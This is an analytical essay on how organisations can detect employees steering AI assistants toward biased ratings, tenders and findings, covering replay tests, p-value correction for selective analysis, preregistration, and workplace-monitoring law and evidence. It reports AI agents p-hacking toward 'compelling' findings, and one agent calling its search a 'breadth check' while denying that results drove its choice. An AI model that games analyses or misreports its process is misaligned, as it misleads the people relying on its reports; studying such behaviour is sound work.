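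Wells Fargo, a large US bank, shows how long a shared practice can last. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that sales abuses there went back to 2002 and led the bank to fire 5,300 employees over five years. The board says it didn't know that number until the authorities announced a penalty in 2016. The board's own investigation, summarised in Wells Fargo (2017), blamed the bank's culture, structure and leadership. Comparing two employees under the same sales pressure would have revealed little about the practice they shared, but the total number of dismissals should have worried anyone who saw it.

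A deployer needs a standard from outside the unit. For the insurer, this could be the share of rejected complaints that an independent ombudsman later overturns. For performance reviews, it could be the department's ratings before a new bonus rule, or those of a department that does similar work without the rule. If the share of "below expectations" ratings jumps from 10% to 25% in the month the rule starts, no single manager will stand out, but the deployer should find out who wrote the rule.

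### What a flag justifies

At a precision of 4%, about 24 of every 25 flagged operators did nothing wrong. A flag can justify having someone outside the operator's chain of command read the session and compare it with the full file, but not telling the operator's boss or adding a note to a personnel record. The deployer should delete flags that turn out to be false. Otherwise, a copywriter who rewords everything ten times and is flagged every month will have twelve flags after a year, and a careless reader may count them as twelve separate pieces of evidence when they all reflect one habit.

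Employers have faced this problem with lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) warns that screening everyone to catch a few security threats could stall the careers of many loyal employees or require expensive investigations to clear them. According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), polygraphs distinguish lies from truth well above chance in investigations of specific, known events, but are too inaccurate for screening.

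Flags from an AI log are likewise more useful when there is a specific reason for suspicion. Suppose an analyst complains that a review was rigged, and one in five such complaints is correct. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as before, a flag on that review would be right about 92% of the time, compared with 4% in a search of all sessions. The real figure is probably lower, because a manager writing a harsh but honest review may try many wordings and so trigger false alarms more often than other people.

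## Rerunning the analysis: testing the conclusion instead of the person

An analyst who disputes a rating mostly wants to know whether it is fair. The deployer can look into that by rerunning the analysis, without settling what the manager intended. This avoids much of the trouble with flags, because the deployer is testing a document and doesn't have to suspect anybody.

An exact repeat proves little, though. In the warehouse example, the director's third prompt limited the comparison to the two quarters when a roof repair pushed up Derby's costs. Anyone who gives the same assistant that prompt and those figures will probably find Leicester cheaper too. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) make the same point about research in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. A reader who reruns the reported prompt on the reported model may get similar outputs and conclude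 that the result is reproducible, even though the researcher chose that prompt because it produced the result.

Repeating the analysis exactly can still expose two kinds of laundering. If someone changed the verdict in a word processor, the assistant's answer will differ from the one in the document. And if the operator asked a fair question many times and kept the harshest reply, another twenty runs will show that such replies are rare. To catch anything else, the deployer has to change the wording, the model, the data or the person doing the analysis.

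### The selection multiplier

Gunsilius and colleagues change the data. Their request for a compelling finding, mentioned earlier, was about a simulated trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. Across the four agents they tested, 54% to 98% of runs reported a significant effect that didn't exist. The agents usually found one because they could choose among nine outcomes, two follow-up dates and any number of subgroups.

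The proposed correction starts from the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. If the analysis is chosen in advance and there is no real effect, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that it is u or lower is u. This no longer holds when an agent looks at the results before choosing an analysis, because it may pick a given analysis mostly on the datasets where it gives a favorable result.

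Let S stand for "the agent selects this analysis". The reader needs the chance of a p-value of u or lower given S, which Bayes' rule supplies:

P(p ≤ u | S) = P(p ≤ u) × P(S | p ≤ u) / P(S) = u × λ

The *selection multiplier*, λ = P(S | p ≤ u) / P(S), is the rate at which the agent picks the analysis on favourable data divided by the rate at which it picks it overall. The corrected p-value is the reported p-value times λ. If the results did not influence the choice, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

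An agent can be reset and run again, so its λ can be estimated in three steps:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's finished code on each.
2. Put the subsamples where the p-value is at least as low as the reported one in a "favourable" group, and the rest in another.
3. Give a fresh copy of the agent the original prompt and one subsample at a time, and count how often it settles on the same analysis.

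In one test, GPT-6-Luna received the survey data on immigration and welfare, with a request from a fictional pro-immigration think tank to lead with the most compelling finding. It tried six outcomes and picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.0123), which did not suit the client's pro-immigration position. When rerun on 500 favourable subsamples, it chose that analysis again 79 times (15.8%), compared with 32 times (6.4%) on 500 others.

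The overall rate weights those two percentages by how often favourable and unfavourable data would occur if there were no effect. Favourable data would be rare, so the rate is 0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4%, or about 6.5%. The multiplier is therefore 15.8 / 6.5, or about 2.4, and the corrected p-value is about 0.03. The finding is weaker than reported but still significant. In its log, the agent had described the search as a "breadth check" and denied that results were driving it, so a reviewer who relied on the log would have been misled.

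A second experiment is closer to laundering. Gunsilius and colleagues gave the agent a menu of 108 analyses and one of three rules for choosing among them. On the full data, all three rules led to the same analysis, with a p-value of 0.026, so a reader could not distinguish the rules using the finished reports, but could using the replays.

| Rule | Chosen again on favourable subsamples | Chosen again on the others | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
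|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report one named analysis, whatever it shows | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative analysis | 32 of 199 | 23 of 200 | 1.38 | 0.035 |
| Report the named analysis if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 198 of 200 | 9 of 200 | 14.31 | 0.366 |

In the simulated trial, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98% of datasets to 5.1%, about the rate expected from a test chosen in advance. The correction also discards some real findings. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. A finding that fails the correction may therefore still be right.

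Asking the agent how many analyses it tried is a poor substitute for rerunning the analysis. On a well-known dataset about minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and adjusted its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, far too high to support the finding. The replays gave a p-value of 0.053. Across replays on parts of the same data, the agent's count ranged from 6 to 194. Disclosing the number of attempts is still useful, but it doesn't show how much the results influenced the choice of analysis.

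### An operator who revises the prompt

Gunsilius and colleagues hold the human's prompt fixed and assume the person wrote it without looking at the data. They explicitly exclude cases where the person reads the first answer and then changes the request, which many operators would do to steer the tool.

If the deployer replayed the director's third prompt, every copy of the assistant would compare the last two quarters, because the prompt specified that comparison. The copies would do so whether the data were favourable or unfavourable, so the multiplier would be 1. The analysis would therefore pass the test, although the director had rejected two earlier answers to get it. But the replays could detect the effect of pressure in the opening prompt if the director had started by asking for the most compelling case for closing Derby and left the choice of period to the assistant.

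A deployer with a complete log can partly work around this by replaying the director's *first* request, without the words that name the desired conclusion, to see what the assistant concludes without being steered. This is a different test, so it doesn't give a corrected p-value. But if 19 of 20 runs recommend keeping Derby, the board has learned something important about the paper it is considering.

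The method also needs data that can be divided into many comparable parts. The immigration survey covered 46 countries and the minimum-wage study 410 restaurants, whereas an annual review concerns one person and perhaps a few dozen documents. The method also takes a lot of computing. The minimum-wage test took 3,000 replays, and in some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code took to run. The replays must use the same model and settings as the original, so a deployer should record the exact version, and the replays can't be run if the vendor has retired it.

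### Committing before the next model exists

Thomas and colleagues change the model. Ordinary preregistration works because the researcher commits to a plan before the data exist. It works badly when the "data" are a language model's answers, because a researcher can try a hundred prompts first and register the winner. Thomas and colleagues therefore have the researcher commit before the model exists:

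1. Settle the prompt, the settings and the statistical test on current models.
2. Register them with a timestamp, together with a precise rule for which future models qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying release.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

They tried this on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and presumably none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. A configuration (a prompt with its settings) counted as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or the second day as lower in at least 53% of the pairs.

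Across 20 models and 11 configurations, the next model would have blocked 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%). Thomas and colleagues then registered their own experiment in March 2026. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the latest model before registration failed on the first eligible model after it.

The diary figure is less impressive than it looks, because many of the "hacks" may have been luck. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts, so a lucky hack would fail to repeat about 69% of the time even without the protocol. Model answers aren't coin tosses, so the comparison is rough. But by the paper's calculation, a statistically significant lean would have required 59%, and only two of the 44 hacks reached it. The experiment shows that weak hacks often disappear on the next model, but it provides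 much less evidence about strong ones.

Committing to a configuration in advance probably does more to prevent hacking than changing the model. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that worked as a hack, so a researcher who waited for a newer model without registering a configuration could have searched again and found one. A researcher who registers a single configuration gets one try, and even the configuration that had worked best so far would have failed at least 60% of the time.

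The protocol as designed requires waiting for the next eligible model. That delay is tolerable for a journal article but too long for an office that must decide this week, for example because bids expire on Friday. For releases between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait would have been 10.3 days and the mean 14.5.

For recurring work, waiting for a new model may not delay anything. A personnel department could finalize its review prompt in September and run the December reviews on the first approved model released in between. Finalizing the prompt early is also ordinary preregistration, an older protection that works with any model. Nobody can tailor a prompt to evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as the rest of the year's record or the bids for a tender that hasn't opened.

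For an urgent decision, the deployer could keep one approved model out of the tools it gives operators, and run the operator's final prompt on that model before deciding. This test is weaker, since the operator may have tried the same model on a personal account. If the decision can be reversed, the deployer could instead decide now and rerun the analysis on the next release. This suits a one-year contract with a break clause better than a dismissal, which is hard to undo.

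Rerunning the analysis would not help if someone had doctored the file. The researchers in the experiment could change the prompt and settings but not the data. If a manager removes three emails from the record, they will be missing from every rerun, whichever model is used.

### Mapping the defensible answers

A reviewer could also compare the reported conclusion with all the others a competent analyst might have reached. The operator can reasonably disagree with the reviewer's choice of a single alternative, but would find a range of alternatives harder to dismiss.

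Miao and colleagues built such a range from their immigration experiment. They combined the 20 agents on each side with 20 that had no stated view, expecting the opposed agents to try analyses that a neutral analyst would ignore. They also kept every specification the agents tried, not only those they reported. Of the 6,000 or so specifications, 4,392 passed a methodological review by another model. Building the range cost about $100.

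The reported result gets an *m-value*, which is twice the smaller of two shares:

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result as low or lower, share with a result as high or higher)

A result in the middle of the range has an m-value near 1, and one at the edge has an m-value near 0. The middle 95% of the map ran from a strongly significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare to a significant positive one, so an operator who wanted either answer could have found a respectable analysis to support it. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used the yearly flow tended to give positive ones.

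Miao and colleagues placed 897 results from human research teams on the map, and 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%. They interpret this as a sign of selective reporting, and it may be. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, so some of the outliers could be sensible approaches that the map leaves out.

An analysis can have a high selection multiplier without an extreme position on the map. About 12% of the analyses that GPT-6-Luna considered for various clients were at least as negative as the one it reported to the think tank, which gives an m-value of about 0.23. The reported result was therefore unremarkable, yet the agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis on favourable data. A deployer should use the map to check whether a conclusion is typical and the replays to check whether the agent chose the analysis for its result.

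Whoever maps the possible results also influences which reports look extreme. Adding an "extremely anti-immigration" persona would add results at the negative end of the map and make a very negative report look more ordinary. Personas may also no longer work as intended. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the persona experiment, 22 of 37 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a significant result that suited their assigned view, much as in the original. None of the agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did. This is reassuring about models that are merely told an opinion, but a map made with such models may be too narrow, which would make honest results look extreme. It seems safer to tell the agents which choices to vary than to rely on their assigned beliefs.

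It is hard to know which choices to vary. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) identified them from 223 finished analyses of the question about football referees, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams. A language model extracted every decision from the code, then grouped the decisions into *forks*. Two decisions are rival options at the same fork if one competent analyst could not do both in the same script.

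This produced 317 forks with 777 options, but only 17 forks were common and contested. A list that earlier researchers had drawn up by hand lacked 60% of the most common decisions, so a reviewer who writes such a list quickly will probably miss many too. Between 7% and 9% of decisions were in the code but not in the written report. That share is uncertain, because it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model did the reading.

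The software deliberately doesn't show which option would push a result up or down, because an operator with a conclusion in mind could use that information to reach it. A reviewer can pick the option they find most defensible at each contested fork, and the software checks that the choices are compatible and finds similar analyses. This commits the reviewer to a standard before they see whether it helps or hurts the operator. Balaji and colleagues haven't yet tried this with real users. Charting the 223 analyses cost $804. Repeating the grouping on identical input gave between 281 and 317 forks, though the common forks were much more stable than the rare ones.

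### A replay test for a grant screen or a staff review

None of these methods was designed for a decision about one person or one application. Most offices need to know whether the conclusion would hold if somebody else had asked the question. They don't need a p-value for that, and a simpler test can give a rough answer.

The deployer first writes a fixed question and a decision rule. It then changes one thing at a time.

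| Change | Example | If the conclusion changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the names in the request | ask for a case for closing Leicester instead of Derby, with the same figures | the request decided the answer |
| Swap the names in the record | give the analyst's record a colleague's name | the model reacted to who the person is |
| Reverse the order | put the second grant application first | the position mattered |
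| Reword the question | "assess reliability" instead of "assess missed deadlines" | the wording mattered |
| Change the model | use three approved assistants | the result depends on the tool |
| Restore the full file | add the documents the operator left out | the omission mattered |
| Move the period | compare every pair of consecutive quarters | the dates mattered |

Three years of warehouse figures contain eleven pairs of consecutive quarters. If Leicester is cheaper only in the pair the director chose, the board can see the problem without statistics.

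Models can favour an option because of where it appears, so the comparison should also vary the order. In the diary experiment, Thomas and colleagues showed the two days in random order and converted the answers back afterwards. Suppose a foundation can fund one more project, and the programme officer's AI-assisted report recommends a river clean-up over a youth theatre. The foundation runs the comparison with three models, three wordings, both orders, and with and without the applicants' names. That makes 36 combinations, and five runs of each make 180. The clean-up wins 80 of the 90 runs in which it comes first, but only 30 of the 90 in which it comes second. Its overall share of 61% hides how much the result depends on the order of the applications, and the foundation should have people read both.

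For the disputed staff review, the most important comparison is between the manager's file and the complete one. With three models, three wordings and ten runs of each combination, the personnel department gets 90 ratings from each file. If the manager's file leads to "below expectations" 63 times and the complete file 7 times, the emails missing from the manager's file account for most of the bad ratings. If the department had varied only the wording and the model, it would have used the manager's file throughout and found the rating fairly stable.

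Models trained in similar ways can make the same mistake, such as undervaluing work that leaves few written traces, so the 90 runs aren't independent. If all three assistants agree, the rating doesn't depend much on which one the manager used, but it could still be wrong.

The people running the test can also repeat it until they get the answer they want. A personnel officer who wants to avoid a dispute could try several sets of wordings until the manager's rating looks normal. The deployer should therefore decide beforehand how many runs to do and what share counts as fragile, say under 20%. It should draw the wordings at random from a stock that operators haven't seen, and only after the manager has submitted the review, because otherwise a careful operator can rehearse. As with any separation of duties, the person who runs the test shouldn't report to the manager.

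If a run costs ten cents, 180 runs cost $18, but assembling the complete file, removing or changing names and reading a sample of the answers might take somebody three hours. For 40 employees that would be 120 hours a year, which is hard to justify if nobody has complained. A deployer could instead test every rating that may lead to dismissal, every rating an employee disputes and a small random sample of the others. Each extra run also sends an employee's personnel record through another model, so the test should use only tools already approved for such records.

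### When the reported result is an outlier

An outlying result shows that the conclusion is fragile, but not that anyone produced it on purpose. Suppose again that one fair run in ten gives "below expectations". An honest manager who asks once gets that rating 10% of the time, and one who is set on it and asks up to ten times gets it 65% of the time. If one manager in 50 keeps asking like that, only about 12% of the managers who end up with the rating went looking for it. The others accepted the first answer they got. The log can often distinguish the two groups because it records how many times each manager asked.

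A consistent result doesn't clear the operator either. Fresh comparisons of Bellingham's bids might have favoured VertexOne every time, but any that used the city's published requirements would have repeated the slant in those requirements. To avoid this, the tester would have had to start from what the departments needed before anyone favoured a vendor.

The deployer often doesn't need to know the manager's intent to decide whether the rating should stand. It can attach one line to the review, such as "7 of 90 runs on the complete record gave this rating", and have a second person read the record before the rating counts. The manager may have good reasons for the rating that aren't in any document, and can put them in writing under their own name. If the manager has none, the department can correct the rating without proving that anybody deleted the emails deliberately.

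## Studies of monitored workers: privacy, law and chilling effects

A replay test uses the record behind one decision, but a search through prompt logs also covers other employees' prompts. Staff who know about the search may trust their employer less, ask fewer questions or switch to AI tools their employer doesn't monitor. Researchers have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, mostly in call centres and laboratory experiments. Few of the tasks studied resemble working with an AI assistant, so the findings apply only roughly.

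### Performance, stress and misconduct

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled the results of 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*. They expressed each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
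| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behaviour includes wasting the employer's resources, humiliating colleagues and working less than agreed. The effects of monitoring are all small. Its correlation with stress, for example, is 0.11, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress. An employer that starts searching prompt logs should expect some irritation and no gain in output.

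The last row may reflect misconduct leading to monitoring as well as the reverse, since a shop that loses a lot of stock has a reason to install cameras. Only one of the studies behind the row took place in a laboratory, and researchers in field studies rarely choose at random who gets monitored. If monitoring does increase misconduct, that is worrying, because employers monitor staff partly to prevent it.

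*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covered 17,512 people and found a somewhat stronger link with stress (0.19). The link with a sense of invaded privacy was stronger still (0.34), but it came from only four samples and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. This early version of the analysis also found a slight improvement in task performance, but the version the team later published found no evidence of one.

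How the employer uses the data may matter more than whether it collects them. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of −0.31 with job satisfaction and 0.27 with stress when the system gave workers feedback, and −0.10 and −0.02 when it did not. The two sets of figures come from different studies of different jobs, so feedback may not explain the difference. Still, scoring each manager's prompts every week would probably upset people more than keeping a log that is opened only for a reason.

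### Whether monitored people cheat less

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored ones were more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions and steal office equipment. To test whether monitoring caused the rule-breaking, they gave 200 other employees a series of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they would be working under electronic surveillance. The employees who were told this cheated more than the others.

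The researchers' explanation is that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct and instead hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible. A manager might similarly reason that the company's software would have flagged an improper prompt.

Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, found the opposite in 392 American restaurants. Servers there sometimes pocketed a customer's cash and then voided the sale. New software searched the till records for this kind of theft and sent managers a weekly report naming the servers. The installation team's travel schedule determined when each restaurant got the software, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with similar ones still waiting.

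Identifiable theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant, and revenue rose by about 7%. Most of the change came from servers who stayed and changed their behavior. The software reported only thefts too blatant for a server to explain away, so some servers may have switched to subtler methods. The higher revenue suggests they didn't simply replace one kind of theft with another, although some of the increase may have come from servers working harder for tips.

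In a third experiment, reported in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored some students' accuracy. Monitoring improved accuracy only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, and it made the students less punctual. About 10% of the students stole. The monitoring didn't cover theft and had no effect on it.

These results are consistent if monitoring deters the particular act it can prove and does little good otherwise. Pierce and colleagues also cite a call-centre experiment by Nagin and colleagues in which a higher risk of audit led some workers to fabricate fewer reports of donations. Fabricating a report is closer to laundering than stealing the price of a drink is. A deployer's announcement that "we monitor AI use" resembles the vague surveillance in the experiment by Thiel and colleagues. An announcement that the personnel department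 will compare one review in five with the complete record resembles the restaurant software, because a missing email is easy to prove. A leading question is much harder to prove, so a threat to punish them will probably deter fewer people.

### Purpose, notice and a say in the rules

Only limited evidence supports the advice employers often hear that staff will accept monitoring if they know what it is for. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring without a stated purpose had a correlation of −0.05 with task performance, compared with 0.20 for monitoring with an administrative or safety purpose. Attitudes were also worse without a stated purpose, but that result came from three samples and could be due to chance. Siegel and colleagues found no reliable difference between purposes, and had too few studies to test whether purpose affects misconduct.

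The evidence for giving workers notice is somewhat better. Ravid and colleagues report that more transparent and less invasive monitoring goes with more positive attitudes. Transparency doesn't seem to remove the stress of being monitored, which was about the same for every monitoring purpose they could compare.

In the cheating experiment, Thiel and colleagues varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the promised cash reward. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated cheated less. The article then advises giving employees a say in the rules and access to their own data, which is sensible but goes beyond what the experiment tested. It also cites a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%, but people can accept monitoring without becoming more honest.

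Employers still have a plausible reason to involve staff. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes research on employees who refrain from cheating because they feel some loyalty to their employer. Strict monitoring may erode that loyalty. An employer that treats all its managers as suspects could lose the goodwill of the many who would never have rigged a review, and those managers are also the most likely to report someone who did.

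Everett and Bellingham, the two Washington cities whose logs became public, both consulted unions about their AI rules, according to *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025). Everett received comments on its draft in July 2025, and Bellingham emailed union leaders a draft that ChatGPT had helped to write. The useful questions for a union are who can open a chat, how long the employer keeps it, and whether a manager can use it in an unrelated dispute.

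### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

A chilling effect occurs when people give up legitimate activity because they believe someone is watching. It is hard to measure because the researcher has to count things that people didn't do. Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), tried to measure it by comparing how often people read 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", before and after June 2013. That month, newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about online surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

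Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million, or 19%. Penney then fitted separate trend lines to the 17 months before June 2013 and the months after, and found an immediate drop of about 995,000 views, a third of May's total. The disclosures reached everyone at once, so there was no true control group, but Penney used groups of less sensitive articles for comparison.

Penney's study became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought against the NSA. The US Justice Department hired a statistician to criticise the study. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, objects that Penney's model assumes a break in June 2013 instead of estimating from the data when any break occurred. Of the 48 articles, 35 had their busiest month before May 2013, 11 after the disclosures, and only two in May. Salzberg also found no long-term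 decline in data running to November 2018.

The first objection is a good one. Views of the articles on Iran and Pakistan, two of the most popular in the set, peaked in 2012 and then declined unevenly. The disclosures can't explain a decline that began in 2012. The count of peaks is less damaging than Salzberg suggests. News events push page views up and down, so a real drop in June doesn't require a peak in May. By Salzberg's count, 37 of the 48 articles peaked before June 2013, although only 17 of the 32 months came before it. Readership was therefore generally higher before the disclosures, and the dispute is over why it fell.

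Penney (2019) replied in *Second Penney Declaration* that such studies normally use combined data, and that Salzberg's graph of all 48 articles hid most of them at the bottom of a scale reaching 600,000 views. The lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it (ACLU, *Wikimedia v. NSA*).

Other research from the period points to a smaller or shorter effect. Penney reviews a study by Marthews and Tucker that found fewer Google searches for sensitive terms after the disclosures, and one by Preibusch in which changes in privacy behaviour "faded quickly". In an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert, the risk of embarrassing publicity had little effect on what people did. A temporary chilling effect seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

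The chilling effect could be stronger for an employer's assistant than for Wikipedia. Few Wikipedia readers had reason to think that an official would ever look at their reading, while an employee may know who can open the log and that this person also decides on promotions. But people use an assistant many times a day and may stop thinking about the log after a week.

Researchers could test this in the Washington cities by comparing what staff asked chatbots before and after August 2025, when news stories showed them that reporters could get their chats. A fall in personal questions would suggest a chilling effect, but Everett was moving its staff from ChatGPT to Copilot at about the same time, which would complicate the comparison.

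Chilling effects can also harm the employer. An employee who is afraid of looking incompetent may stop asking questions the employer should want people to ask, such as "Did I misread this invoice?" or "Is it fair to count late reports from the month she was ill?" A manager who is rigging a review, however, can keep using the assistant by wording the request more politely.

### What people tell a chatbot

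Most people think about the recipient before they send an email. Their prompts to an AI tool often contain what they would leave out of an email, such as an angry first draft, something they don't understand, or background that a colleague would already know. For example, an employee who wants a useful answer about a difficult conversation has to explain what makes it difficult.

The released Washington logs contain many examples. OPB reports that city employees asked ChatGPT how to help a staff member with ADHD be more productive, how to tell a co-worker that their performance was poor, and how to express sympathy to someone whose relative was ill. One wanted to decline a birthday invitation politely and asked, "Can I just say I'm too peopled out today". Another asked how to tell whether a colleague was addicted to AI. A Bellingham employee described having trouble convincing "the local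 government that I work for" to fund climate action.

None of this is misconduct, but some of it could hurt an employee if the wrong supervisor read it. The logs also expose people who never used the tool. The colleague with ADHD didn't choose to have the diagnosis entered into a chatbot. Bre Garcia, a Bellingham resident, emailed the city about an unploughed street, and a city employee pasted the email into ChatGPT to get a reply. Garcia learned of this when reporters sent a screenshot from the log.

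Reviewers who read prompts looking for steering will also learn about workers' illnesses, quarrels and job searches. They can't avoid this by skipping personal chats, because people mix topics. A manager might ask about a sick parent and an analyst's rating in the same conversation, and the parent's illness may explain why the question about the rating was badly worded.

### Outsiders with a right to read

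Public records laws let reporters, political opponents and curious neighbours ask for a public-sector employer's log. For staff, this amounts to monitoring by outsiders, and their employer can't promise it won't happen.

Sanford reports that records officers redacted employees' personal information and details of performance reviews from several chats before releasing them. Many chats still contained sensitive details, which the cities released because they didn't meet the legal threshold for redaction. The reporters chose not to name individual employees, since they weren't public-facing officials, but another requester could have published the names.

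This kind of access reaches senior people better than internal monitoring does, because the requester doesn't report to them. But it works only if a record exists. The request returned no chats from elected officials, although Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said she had used both ChatGPT and Claude for work. She hadn't been logged in, so the service saved nothing. She called the work "transitory" and said she now makes sure to log in.

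A city could reduce the burden on its staff by giving them a clear rule about what belongs in a work account. Examples would help, because a supervisor can't learn from "don't enter sensitive information" how to ask for advice about an employee with ADHD. The supervisor could start by leaving out the employee's name, job title and department.

### Taking prompts elsewhere

Many people use AI tools that their employer doesn't control, and most of them aren't hiding anything. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries in 2024 and found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. About half were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks. Microsoft had an interest in the result because it sells AI tools for employers to approve and provide. Many employers have bought such tools since the survey. The city of Everett paid for four ChatGPT subscriptions,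 while other employees used the free version.

Closer monitoring gives people another reason to use their own accounts. Siegel and colleagues note that monitoring office computers to stop people wasting time online became less important once employees had smartphones. An operator who wants to rig a review can likewise use an AI app on their own phone. The restaurant servers couldn't avoid monitoring this way, because every order had to go through the till.

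Everett decided to allow only Copilot, with exemptions for other tools, while Bellingham encouraged Copilot but let staff choose. Everett's rule should put more of the work in one log if Copilot is good enough that staff want to use it. If it isn't, they may use Copilot only for harmless requests and make the rest on their phones. Bellingham's IT director thought controlling the tools tightly was "not productive" because they change so fast.

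A deployer can't stop people from using AI tools on their own phones, but it can check the finished document wherever the text came from. It can also require a rating or bid score to come from a run on the approved system. A manager may still try out prompts on a personal account, but would then have to reproduce the result on the approved system with the standard question and the complete file.

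### What the law allows

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers prompt logs that can be linked to a person. An employer needs a specific purpose, may process only the data necessary for it, and must be able to show that its interest outweighs the effect on employees. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because an employee can't easily refuse. They must usually also assess the risks in writing before starting systematic monitoring.

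"Detecting rigged tenders and staff reviews" is a specific purpose, whereas "understanding how people use AI" is so broad that it could justify reading almost anything. An employer that collected logs to detect rigged tenders generally can't use them later to find out who is looking for another job. Health information has extra protection, so reading every chat is particularly hard to defend when reading a tenth of them would serve the purpose.

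Telling staff about monitoring isn't enough to make it lawful. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read private messages on a work account and dismissed him. It held that the Romanian courts should have asked whether the employer gave proper notice, why it needed to read the contents, and whether something less intrusive would have worked.

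Regulators have fined employers for collecting material much like what prompts contain. In 2020, Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. Staff found out when a technical error made the files visible to the whole company for a few hours. In December 2024, France's regulator fined a property company €40,000 for constantly filming employees and using software that took regular screenshots and counted time without typing or mouse movement as inactivity.

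In some countries, the employer also needs the agreement of a works council, an elected body that represents staff. German works councils have a say in technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which would normally include an assistant with prompt logs. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court considered a case in which a works council tried to stop staff from using ChatGPT. The court found no monitoring for the council to decide on, because staff used private accounts that the employer couldn't see into. An employer may therefore have to negotiate before it introduces a logged tool, but not before it tolerates an unlogged one.

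The EU's AI Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk uses include monitoring staff, so software that searches managers' prompts for signs of dishonesty could require this notice even if the AI assistant itself does not. The requirement doesn't apply until December 2027, but an employer that buys a detector now will probably still have it then.

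American employees have much less protection. Federal law generally lets private employers monitor their own systems if they have a business reason or the employees' consent, which is often a line in the staff handbook. Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to disclose electronic monitoring. Labour law forbids employers to spy on union organising, so a reviewer who finds a draft union leaflet in a chat should close it and keep no note. For most other purposes, employers set their own limits.

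### Four ways to look

A deployer can choose how much of the log anyone reads. The comparison below uses invented numbers, mostly from the earlier example of rare misconduct. Staff hold 10,000 sessions a year. Of these, 1,000 feed into ratings, valuations or tenders, each for a different decision, and 10 of the 1,000 involve laundering. A reviewer or detector recognises 90% of the laundering it examines, and the detector also flags 2% of innocent sessions. Auditors check one decision in five. Three of the ten victims complain, as do 12 people whose complaints turn out to be wrong.

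| Design | Chats that people read | Laundering caught, out of 10 | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading of all logs | 10,000 | 9 | altered files, personal accounts |
| Automated flags on the 1,000, names hidden until two people agree to reveal them | about 29 | 9 | the same, plus methods the detector wasn't built for |
| Random audits of finished decisions | none at first | about 2 | decisions outside the sample |
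| Sealed logs opened on complaint | 15 | about 3 | victims who don't know they have a complaint |

Both figures of 9 are generous, because some operators will have altered the files and nobody has demonstrated a detector this accurate for laundering.

Reading every session in full is the easiest design to reject. At ten minutes per session, it would take about 1,670 hours a year, and 9,000 of the sessions have nothing to do with an impartial decision. It would also give the readers a great deal of power over their colleagues.

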